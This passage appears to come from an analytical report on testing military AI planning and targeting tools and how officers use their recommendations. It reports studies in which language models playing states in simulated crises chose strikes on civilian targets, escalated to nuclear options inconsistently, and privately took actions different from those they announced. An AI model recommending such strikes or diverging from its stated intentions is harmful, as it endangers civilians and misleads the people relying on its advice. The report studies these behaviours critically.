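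The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more positive account. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts can both be true if the people also made many mistakes. The effect of the adjustment suggests that developers can fix such faults easily. But it also means that one fault was spoiling at least a fifth of that tool's recommendations, and that the developers needed scored answers to find it.

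The problems in DASH-3, in September, were broader. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97% on the same measure.

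A lot of human work went into the 97%. The company behind that tool had "normalized all the data", as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, put it. It had also adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing so that its software could use them. The people in the trial had the same briefing, about 20 pages that included statistics on missiles and jammers, and Ohlund said that they often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. Software that has well-prepared data will keep track of more facts than tired officers can, which would be an advantage in a headquarters if somebody there had time to prepare the data.

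The human participants were also a weak standard of comparison. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most had experience of air operations only, and one was a junior airman who knew little about electronic warfare. They were used to classified networks with real performance data, but had to work with unclassified approximations. This group's score of 48% is therefore poor evidence of how well an experienced staff would plan the kind of operation it has rehearsed for years.

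The Air Force, which is developing the network that these tools would join, judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software, how many plans they scored or how the other tools did. The other tools' scores matter because the best of several tools will look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce viable plans 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The top scorer would typically reach about 90% by chance alone. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score below 97% next time.

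DASH-3 also did little to show whether the tools had overcome the weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added it by hand as events such as a closed airfield or a delay. This removed the need to infer the weather's effects, such as which weapons are ruled out when a report says "cloudy". Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations, meaning invented facts, but he considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. He also pointed out that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in his team's framework.

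### Ten hours to check one problem

The Department of War reports that in DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The trial did not establish how long an officer needs to check a solution, but two minutes is a modest allowance for comparing the aircraft, fuel, weapon, target and weather. At that rate, one officer would need about 10 hours to check one company's solutions to a single problem, and about 200 hours for all 20 problems. Ten officers sharing the work would still need about 20 hours each.

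The allowance also changes how the smaller batch in General Claude's comparison looks.

| | Software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 10 | 3 |
| Time to write them | 8 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Time to check them at 2 minutes each | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total | about 20 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time per checked plan | about 2 minutes | about 7 minutes |

The software writes each plan 400 times faster than the staff, but it is less than four times faster once checking is included. In about the same time, the headquarters would have ten plans to choose from with the software, or three without it. The software's real advantage may be smaller, because officers who build a plan by hand will already have looked at some of the factors that need checking.

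If 70% of the 300 options are viable, an officer who reads three at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one that would work. The other 297 are worth having only if one of them is much better than the rest, and the officer would have to spend the ten hours reading them all or trust the software's own ranking to find it. A second program could help a great deal by rejecting every plan that breaks a stated limit, such as fuel. But it would catch only errors involving factors that someone had thought to include, and the infrared error arose because the tool had left out the weather.

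Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, would instead limit the tools to uses narrow enough that officers still have a good intuition of what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This is a sensible way to start, but officers have the best intuition about the problems they already solve well, so the rule keeps the software away from the large, unfamiliar problems on which people were weakest in DASH-3.

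### COA-GPT and the four bridges

The US Army's experimental plan generator, COA-GPT, comes closer to the work of a brigade staff. Its first published test involved getting a force across a river. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on a commercial language model, GPT-4 Turbo, without retraining it. They put all the information it needed in the prompt.

1. Standing instructions tell the model that it assists a military commander. They list the orders it may give and include short extracts from doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence.
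2. The staff supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. A version that can read images also receives a map.
3. The model writes one or more courses of action. Each has a name, a summary, an argument that the plan is feasible, and exactly one order for every friendly unit: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
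4. The software draws the plan on a map. The commander replies in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan.
5. Once the commander approves, a simulator plays the plan out and reports the losses.

The model's feasibility argument in step 3 does not independently check the plan, because the same model wrote both. The simulator checks the plan, but only for the factors it simulates.

The test used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II as its simulator. Sixteen friendly units had to cross from west to east by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times.

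Even without human feedback, the text-only version beat earlier AI methods on average, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After two rounds of feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. It also lost more friendly units than the expert, who had the fewest losses and destroyed the most enemies. The scoring makes this easy to miss because a plan that loses two more friendly units and destroys two more enemy units gets the same total, though a commander who must fight again soon may not consider that an even trade.

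Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses arose from the way the tool gave orders. It gave each unit one order at the start, which the unit followed to the end, while the expert steered units with a mouse and keyboard throughout. This put the software at an unfair disadvantage, but the human feedback helped it. The feedback consisted of the same two instructions every time, and the second was already most of a plan. It told the tool to give one bridge to the scout, split most of the remaining force into two groups and send them towards the enemy's artillery. Some of the improvement therefore reflects the quality of the person's idea and the tool's ability to follow it.

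The enemy's behavior also made the test easier. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at three crossings and fired when opposing units came within range, and its aircraft flew the same patrol route each time. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge this and list an enemy with its own intentions as future work.

COA-GPT's July 2026 trial at Fort Irwin was part of an exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. The account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes soldiers' feedback and plans for refinement but gives no scores. Until the Army publishes results, the only public evidence on the quality of COA-GPT's plans is the 2024 figures, which come from one scenario in a video game. Those figures are a poor guide to the current tool, because the researchers can now swap its components, presumably including the language model, without rebuilding the rest, and a newer model may well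 plan better.

Speed is much easier to report than accuracy. In DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*, instructors at the US Army's staff college describe a wargame with an AI agent in which 32 students completed nine turns in a day, when about two is usual in a dice-driven game. The students could examine more plans and consequences, which is useful in a classroom, but the speed doesn't show whether the game's outcomes were right.

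### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models on crises that have no correct answer, to see which actions the models choose and whether they choose consistently. In most of these tests the model acts as a government, far above brigade level. The tests are still relevant to headquarters because general-purpose models from the same developers now power staff tools.

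*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 studies that began this line of work. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations and found that most escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US-China conflict and found that the models could be more aggressive. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a request, or running it again, changed the decisions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these studies are best read as the source of the questions investigated in later tests.

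Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's method to measure how often models chose to strike civilian targets, which the law of war requires forces to distinguish from military ones. Each simulation had six anonymous nations, all run by the same model, in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each nation received a summary of events, wrote out its reasoning and chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

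Drinkall ran each of three models through 30 simulations, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. To measure severity, he gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. The figure was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
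|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | two-thirds | about a third | a sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o all struck civilian targets in some simulations. The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between Llama and Gemini. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

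Six nations each choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and choosing at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Even Llama's 3.47 is far below that, so the models were largely avoiding these targets. For a legal adviser, though, one recommended strike on a hospital is too many. The study does not compare the models with officers playing the same game. Drinkall also accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half the listed actions were strikes, and that the simulation left out random events and uncertain information.

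The rise in expected harm over time is harder to interpret. It might mean that models become less careful as an exchange gets longer, which would be a serious problem for a tool that refines a plan over many rounds. But the conflict was also more violent in the later turns, and every nation was responding to copies of the same model. Giving a model a late-stage crisis as a fresh request would separate these explanations.

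Jensen and colleagues ran the largest retest on newer models. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the framing and the country the model was advising, and put each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the escalation scenarios, the choices ranged from no escalation, through the threat or use of conventional force, to the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

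Each model was given every escalation prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For comparison with the 43%, a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give that answer all five times on about 44% of them (0.85⁵). An officer who asked such a model once would get a different answer from its usual one about one time in seven, with no sign that this had happened.

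Some of the disagreement comes from the test's settings. Jensen and colleagues let the models choose words partly at random and shuffled the options on every run. A headquarters could get steadier answers by turning down the randomness and fixing the order, but the answers wouldn't necessarily be better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

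The country named in the prompt affected the models' answers more than the framing did. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the difference between countries a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. A staff officer who asks a model to play the enemy can't tell from the answer whether it reflects the enemy's doctrine or a stereotype in the training data.

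In these tests the model answers a single question, while *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models against an opponent that could respond. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident. No model gave way or withdrew, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

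The effect of deadlines is the result most relevant to planning tools. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of the timed ones. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the percentages are rough. Even so, testing either model only in open-ended games would have given an army a poor idea of how it would play with a time limit.

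### A change of viewing angle

Measuring brittleness requires training a tool in one set of conditions and scoring it in another, and few of these tests do so. An early attempt by the US Air Force tested target recognition instead of planning. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile from sensor data taken at an oblique angle, and performed well under those conditions. When testers gave it several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result. Military Times dates the test to 2021.

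On the calibration measure, that is a gap of 65 percentage points, more than three times the gap in the invented example of a unit moving to new terrain. The evidence is thin, though. It rests on a general's remarks instead of a published study, and accounts differ even on the weapon. HotHardware describes a surface-to-air missile, while Defense One's original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes a surface-to-surface one. The testers also changed the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the gap. The test is still useful because neither change was unusual. A drone that flies over a position instead of past it will produce the same change of angle.

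### From set problems to war on land

A set problem specifies the mission, the relevant facts and the available units. On a real operation, the staff has to establish these itself. A tool could score 97% on set problems and still be of little help to a staff that has misunderstood its orders.

The information in a set problem is also unusually complete and reliable. The DASH-3 briefing included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Air planners often have such figures because they work with a limited number of expensive machines whose performance engineers have measured. A land brigade has thousands of soldiers and hundreds of vehicles, and its plan may depend on whether a track will bear a fuel truck after rain or how tired a battalion is after three nights without sleep. These facts are seldom in a spreadsheet, and any reports of them will be late, contradictory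 or, if enemy deception succeeds, false.

Poor test results are a better guide to how a tool will perform in war than good ones. If a tool recommends infrared weapons under cloud when it has clean data and a cooperative enemy, there is no reason to expect it to do better with bad data and an uncooperative one. Passing shows only that a tool can handle the difficulties its testers thought to include.

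COA-GPT's test is the closest to the brigade's problem at the river, but it left out most of what makes that problem hard. The four bridges were already standing, and the tool received their coordinates. The sample entries for friendly and enemy units gave a type and an exact position but no information about fuel. The test did not require an engineer to judge whether a bank would hold, or include the possibility that an apparent launcher in the woods was a shadow.

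## Experiments and surveys on how people use AI recommendations

A faulty plan does little harm if the staff notices the fault before the commander acts on it. Researchers have tested how often people notice faults, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A low rate of automation bias doesn't by itself show that people are using a tool well, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would never be misled but would also lose all the good advice.

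In most of these experiments, participants identify a person, an aircraft or a target, because such tasks have known correct answers. These tasks are closer to an analyst checking a classifier's output than to a staff judging a plan.

### Cadets deciding whether to shoot

The Australian Army funded an experiment on whether "vision AI", software that labels the objects in a video, changes decisions to open fire. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the experiment. Their team at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had already run a less controlled pilot study, which suggested that the labels had some influence.

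The participants were officer cadets, 54 in August 2024 and another 27 that September. Each cadet played a gunner operating a weapon by remote control, 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The gunner could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, steering a crosshair with a mouse and clicking to shoot. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. The researchers scored a response as correct if the cadet shot a person who produced a weapon or held fire on anyone else.

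Labels had no significant effect in the first round. The researchers suspected that the scenes were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the second round. The labels again had no significant effect.

| | Clear clips (54 cadets) | Blurred clips (27 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions that were right | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Right with a correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
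| Right with no label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Right with an incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Estimated chance of being right about a rifle | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Estimated chance of being right about a camera | 32.1% | 19.6% |

The last two rows are estimates from the paper's statistical model for the cabin scene when the person wears military clothing and the label is incorrect. The paper presents the three rows on labels as results for the cabin scene alone, but they average out to the totals for both scenes, so they probably cover both.

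The object the person was holding affected the cadets' decisions far more than the label did. The camera had an unusual shape, and most cadets who saw it fired, a mistake that a correct label should have helped prevent. In the clear clips, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report 96.1% accuracy for holding fire and only 68.9% for shooting, and they therefore describe the cadets as hesitant to shoot. But those percentages appear to be shares of the cadets' own choices. If so, nearly every decision to hold fire was right and almost a third of the shots were wrong, which suggests that the cadets were too quick to fire.

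After each clip, the cadets said whether they felt they had decided correctly. Their confidence was very high even when they were wrong, and it was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one. In the blurred round, 22.1% of the answers about incorrect labels described a positive effect on the decision. The researchers think the cadets who gave these answers had already misread the scene and that the incorrect label matched their misreading.

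These results are stronger evidence against a large effect of the labels than against a moderate one. In the second round, each type of label appeared in about 108 decisions. Even if the decisions were independent, which they probably weren't because each cadet made 12 of them, chance could explain a gap of up to about 12 percentage points between correct and incorrect labels. A label that caused one extra mistake in every ten decisions might therefore have gone unnoticed. In the blurred cabin scene, the estimated chance of a right decision was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with none, but the sample was too small for even that gap to be statistically significant.

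Two-thirds of the combinations had a label, and half of those labels were wrong. When the choice is between a weapon and a harmless object, a label that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so cadets who ignored the labels acted sensibly. Many of them reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The researchers suggest making the labels 80% reliable in future experiments, which would be a much better test of whether people can use a tool that is usually right.

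### Experiments in which people followed bad advice

Other experiments have found much more deference. Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants saw images briefly, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then decided whether to fire. A robot adviser agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases and became less accurate. They weren't trained drone crews, and they had little to go on besides a brief look at the images. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people defer when they are unsure, but only weak evidence of how often a trained crew would.

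Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail.

1. Each person did five practice identifications with no time limit and was told the right answer after each one.
2. Ten scored identifications followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured. The last five were harder than the first five.
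3. The person gave an answer, and then usually received advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The description also said whether this adviser had been through extensive testing or was still being tested.
4. The person could then keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Recording people's answers before and after the advice shows when a wrong recommendation has changed someone's mind. In the full sample, people were significantly more likely to switch when they believed the adviser had been well tested. The results also varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident. If officers follow this pattern, a short course that teaches them what a tool can do but little about how it fails might make them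 more likely to accept its mistakes.

People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In the civilian experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made a systematic error. One group then continued without the AI, and its error rate did not fall. The bias also spread to ambiguous images, which suggests that people had learned the AI's faulty rule and were applying it themselves. A headquarters that switches off a defective tool might therefore keep making the tool's mistakes for some time, although nobody has shown this with military staffs.

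### West Point cadets and Israeli soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

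The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier identifications, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that wrong AI advice changed the cadets' answers 8.3% of the time and the civilians' answers 18.2% of the time. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested as when it was still under test. This is encouraging, since a tool's test record ought to affect how far people rely on it.

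The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They knew more about AI and had received military training, but they were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice round, they were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. The cadets may therefore have needed advice less, although an individual's practice score did not predict whether that person would follow wrong advice. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter much because the aircraft task requires no knowledge of technology, but they accept that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

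The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures probably overstate aversion, because they count every case in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, apparently including people whose first answer was already right. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if the count covered every easy identification with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 identifications × 4 of the 9 conditions). The AI was right in about half of those, so the aversion rate could not have gone much above 50% even if nobody had switched. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

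Because of the same method, the 8.3% measures how often a wrong recommendation changed a cadet's mind, not how often a cadet's final answer matched a wrong recommendation. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then made the same mistake, the cadet would have no reason to switch, and the case would count as a successful rejection of bad advice.

The largest experimental study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Showing the reasons for a recommendation reduced the aversion. A reader commenting on that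 post writes that the experiments compared targets recommended by AI with those recommended by human analysts.

This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But people who are reluctant to accept an AI's targets aren't necessarily good at spotting the bad ones, because they may be just as reluctant to accept good ones. Another reader of the post wonders whether the participants would have acted differently if nobody had been studying them. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, describes what seems to be the same research as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. People answering a survey have time to be careful and aren't fighting a battle, so the reluctance may be weaker during operations.

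### What might explain the different results

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had very different evidence of their own. The Australian cadets watched a person for up to 20 seconds, and most were confident about what they saw and said the label hadn't affected them. Holbrook's participants had only a brief glimpse, so they had little reason to prefer their own judgement when the robot disagreed. This suggests that people defer most when they cannot see the evidence for themselves, which is a staff officer's normal situation. At the river, the staff can see 12 launcher symbols on a map but cannot see the southern woods.

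Difficulty probably works in the same way. Cadets most often said that the labels had made no difference in the clear Australian clips, but that in the blurred clips correct labels had helped and incorrect ones had hurt. These answers suggest that the cadets paid more attention to the labels when they could see less, even though the effect on their decisions was too small or too inconsistent for the experiment to detect. Low brightness and blur are also mild forms of difficulty, because the cadets still had a picture to look at.

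A tool's record also affects how closely people check its advice, so the experiments may be falsely reassuring. About half of the advice in the Australian and aircraft experiments was wrong. No army would field a tool that unreliable, and its users would soon learn to ignore it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, an officer has an even chance of seeing 34 recommendations in a row without an error (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). After a few weeks of this, checking each one will feel like wasted effort. Improving a tool can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the staff more likely to miss each one that remains.

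This would also help explain why the Australian cadets lost trust so quickly. They saw an error within their first few clips, before they had any good experience to weigh against it. An officer who sees the first error after months of good advice might forgive it or not notice it.

Experience of the task and knowledge of AI both seem to protect people from bias, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes. The West Point cadets had more of both than the civilians. Neither is the same as headquarters experience, and few of the Australian cadets (three in the first round and one in the second) had been in combat. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services, since age and training might make these groups more or less prone to bias.

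Time pressure has the least direct support of these explanations. Some Australian cadets complained that the clips went on too long and created no sense of urgency, which the researchers think may have reduced their reliance on the labels. In the aircraft task, participants had only seconds to answer, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so comparing easy and hard rounds would not isolate the effect of time pressure. A hurried officer may well check less, but measuring the difference would require giving two groups the same problem and the same advice, with ten minutes for one group and an hour for the other.

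Higher stakes may make people either less or more willing to follow AI. The Israeli participants were warier of AI when more civilians were at risk. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an opposite effect, moral buffering, in which a person follows a machine because doing so spreads the blame and eases the conscience if things go wrong. Laboratory experiments will have trouble producing this effect because participants don't have to live with a real death afterwards.

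### From identifying an aircraft to judging a plan

Wood and colleagues' warning against generalising about military AI also applies to reassuring results. A cadet can reject a false label after comparing it with the object on the screen. A planning officer who doubts that a route will hold up in the rain must find a soil report, call the engineers and redo the timetable, which may take an hour. Because disagreeing with the tool takes much more work in planning than in identification, officers may defer to it more when planning, even if their judgement is just as good.

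Planning tools can also mislead people who make none of the errors that these experiments measured. In every task with a right answer, participants could choose it. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one, with workflows that narrow the decision before the commander knows there is a choice to make. If a tool offered only three ways to cross a river in the north, for example, the commander would have no southern plan to consider.

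Kahn and colleagues could measure errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. The two launchers that the classifier missed among the 1,000 vehicles would lead to errors of omission.

The number of recommendations also matters, and the experiments presented only a few, one at a time. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect people's responses to a recommendation from how they affect the scale and speed at which forces can generate and attack lawful targets. An officer who catches 90% of bad recommendations will miss one out of 10 and 30 out of 300, assuming the officer is as careful with the last as with the first.

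Research on planning itself has begun. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) address the type of tool that brigade staffs are likely to meet. The researchers, from the training company CAE and the British defence laboratory Dstl, start from the observation that workload and fatigue affect military decisions. A staff-college experiment could answer the central question fairly simply. Students would record their own preferred course of action, receive a tool's plan and decide what to recommend. Some plans would contain a planted fault, such as too little fuel, a bridge rated below the heaviest vehicle or an enemy position based on an old report. Instructors would count how many faults each team found, how many sound plans it rejected and how long it took.

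Such a test should use whole staffs. A team might catch more errors than an individual because the supply officer knows the fuel figures and the engineer knows the bridge, but it might catch fewer if each section assumes that another has checked. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures might call for more trust in a tool than its accuracy justifies, which tests of individuals can't reveal. A captain who follows such a procedure has no personal bias to correct. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with team-based laboratory experiments.

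### What officers say about trusting AI

Surveys have reached more senior people than the experiments with cadets. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. In a conjoint experiment, the officers read descriptions of imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. This method lets a researcher infer which features affect stated trust, including ones the officers might not have listed as reasons. Their trust in AI for strategic-level decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

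Lushenko's work on AI-enabled weapons and other battlefield technologies gives a similar picture. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports that service members were generally doubtful about fighting alongside AI in a hypothetical war between the United States and a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how it was regulated. The article says that Lushenko varied nine features of the technology, and that earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers were more descriptive and did not deal specifically with trust. These officers seem unlikely to accept AI outputs uncritically, but they were told the features of each system, and a headquarters staff usually knows less than that about the software it uses.

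Interviews can show where such attitudes come from. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian about automation in command and control. They deliberately chose people from units, brigades, divisions and higher headquarters. *Evolving towards military innovation*, an article also based on interviews with 17 officers, finds that their attitudes came from shared experience of the army's existing digitisation programmes. The officers were beginning to agree that the army should build on those programmes step by step.

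Earlier Australian modernisation programmes had a mixed reception and struggled to deliver all their intended benefits. An officer's opinion of automated command and control may therefore partly reflect experience with earlier digital systems, and may not predict well how the same officer would treat a fluent language model. Neads and colleagues did their interviews before language models reached staff work. Eighteen interviews are enough to reveal a range of views and the reasons behind them, but not to establish what share of the officer corps holds each view.

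People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how they use its advice. The best evidence for this comes from the West Point study, which measured both. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, yet wrong AI advice changed the cadets' answers less than half as often as the civilians'. Within each group, a person's trust score did not predict whether they would follow a wrong recommendation. An army that screened officers with such a questionnaire would learn almost nothing about which of them would catch an error.

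People may also be unable to tell when advice has influenced them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned the robot's moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. Those who went along with its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may well have reached that view independently, but someone the robot had persuaded might sincerely give the same explanation.

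A headquarters could get better evidence than a survey provides by using the method of the aircraft experiment. Officers would write down their own judgement before seeing the tool's recommendation, then record their final decision. After a few exercises with known answers, the unit could count how often the recommendation corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

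## Evidence from working headquarters and military operations

No army appears to have published a count of that kind from a working headquarters. The public evidence on real use consists of official inquiries, statements by named officers, anonymous testimony, and claims by the organisations that build or use the tools. Official inquiries deserve the most weight because investigators can examine logs and question crews, though the institution under investigation often decides how much to release. Anonymous witnesses may know a great deal, but outsiders can't check what they saw or left out.

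### Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US headquarters that deploys at short notice and can command several divisions, received a directive in 2020 to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps" and started an exercise called Scarlet Dragon the same year. The corps' General John Cogbill said in a speech that the exercise began as a way of searching wide-area imagery with machine learning and passing possible targets digitally to whoever would fire (MeriTalk, 2024). The corps was by then using Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform on which Agent Network builds. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) describes how Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons to use against them.

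Most of the claims for Maven are about speed. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* credits the corps' tools with cutting the time between identifying a target and striking it "from days to minutes". *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is a CSET study of the corps. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the study found that the corps had matched an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000 people that was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to confirm a map reference but not to find out whether a building is still a barracks.

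Accuracy figures are scarcer than claims of efficiency. Military Times, citing a Bloomberg report, gives Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then, and the figures don't separate missed objects from false alarms. A tool that is right 60% of the time can still be useful for searching a large area if analysts check its findings properly. But the efficiency claims are based on how many targets the staff processed, not how many were correct.

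### Two exercises at the US Army War College

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises from July 2025 that are closer to ordinary planning. The officers had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

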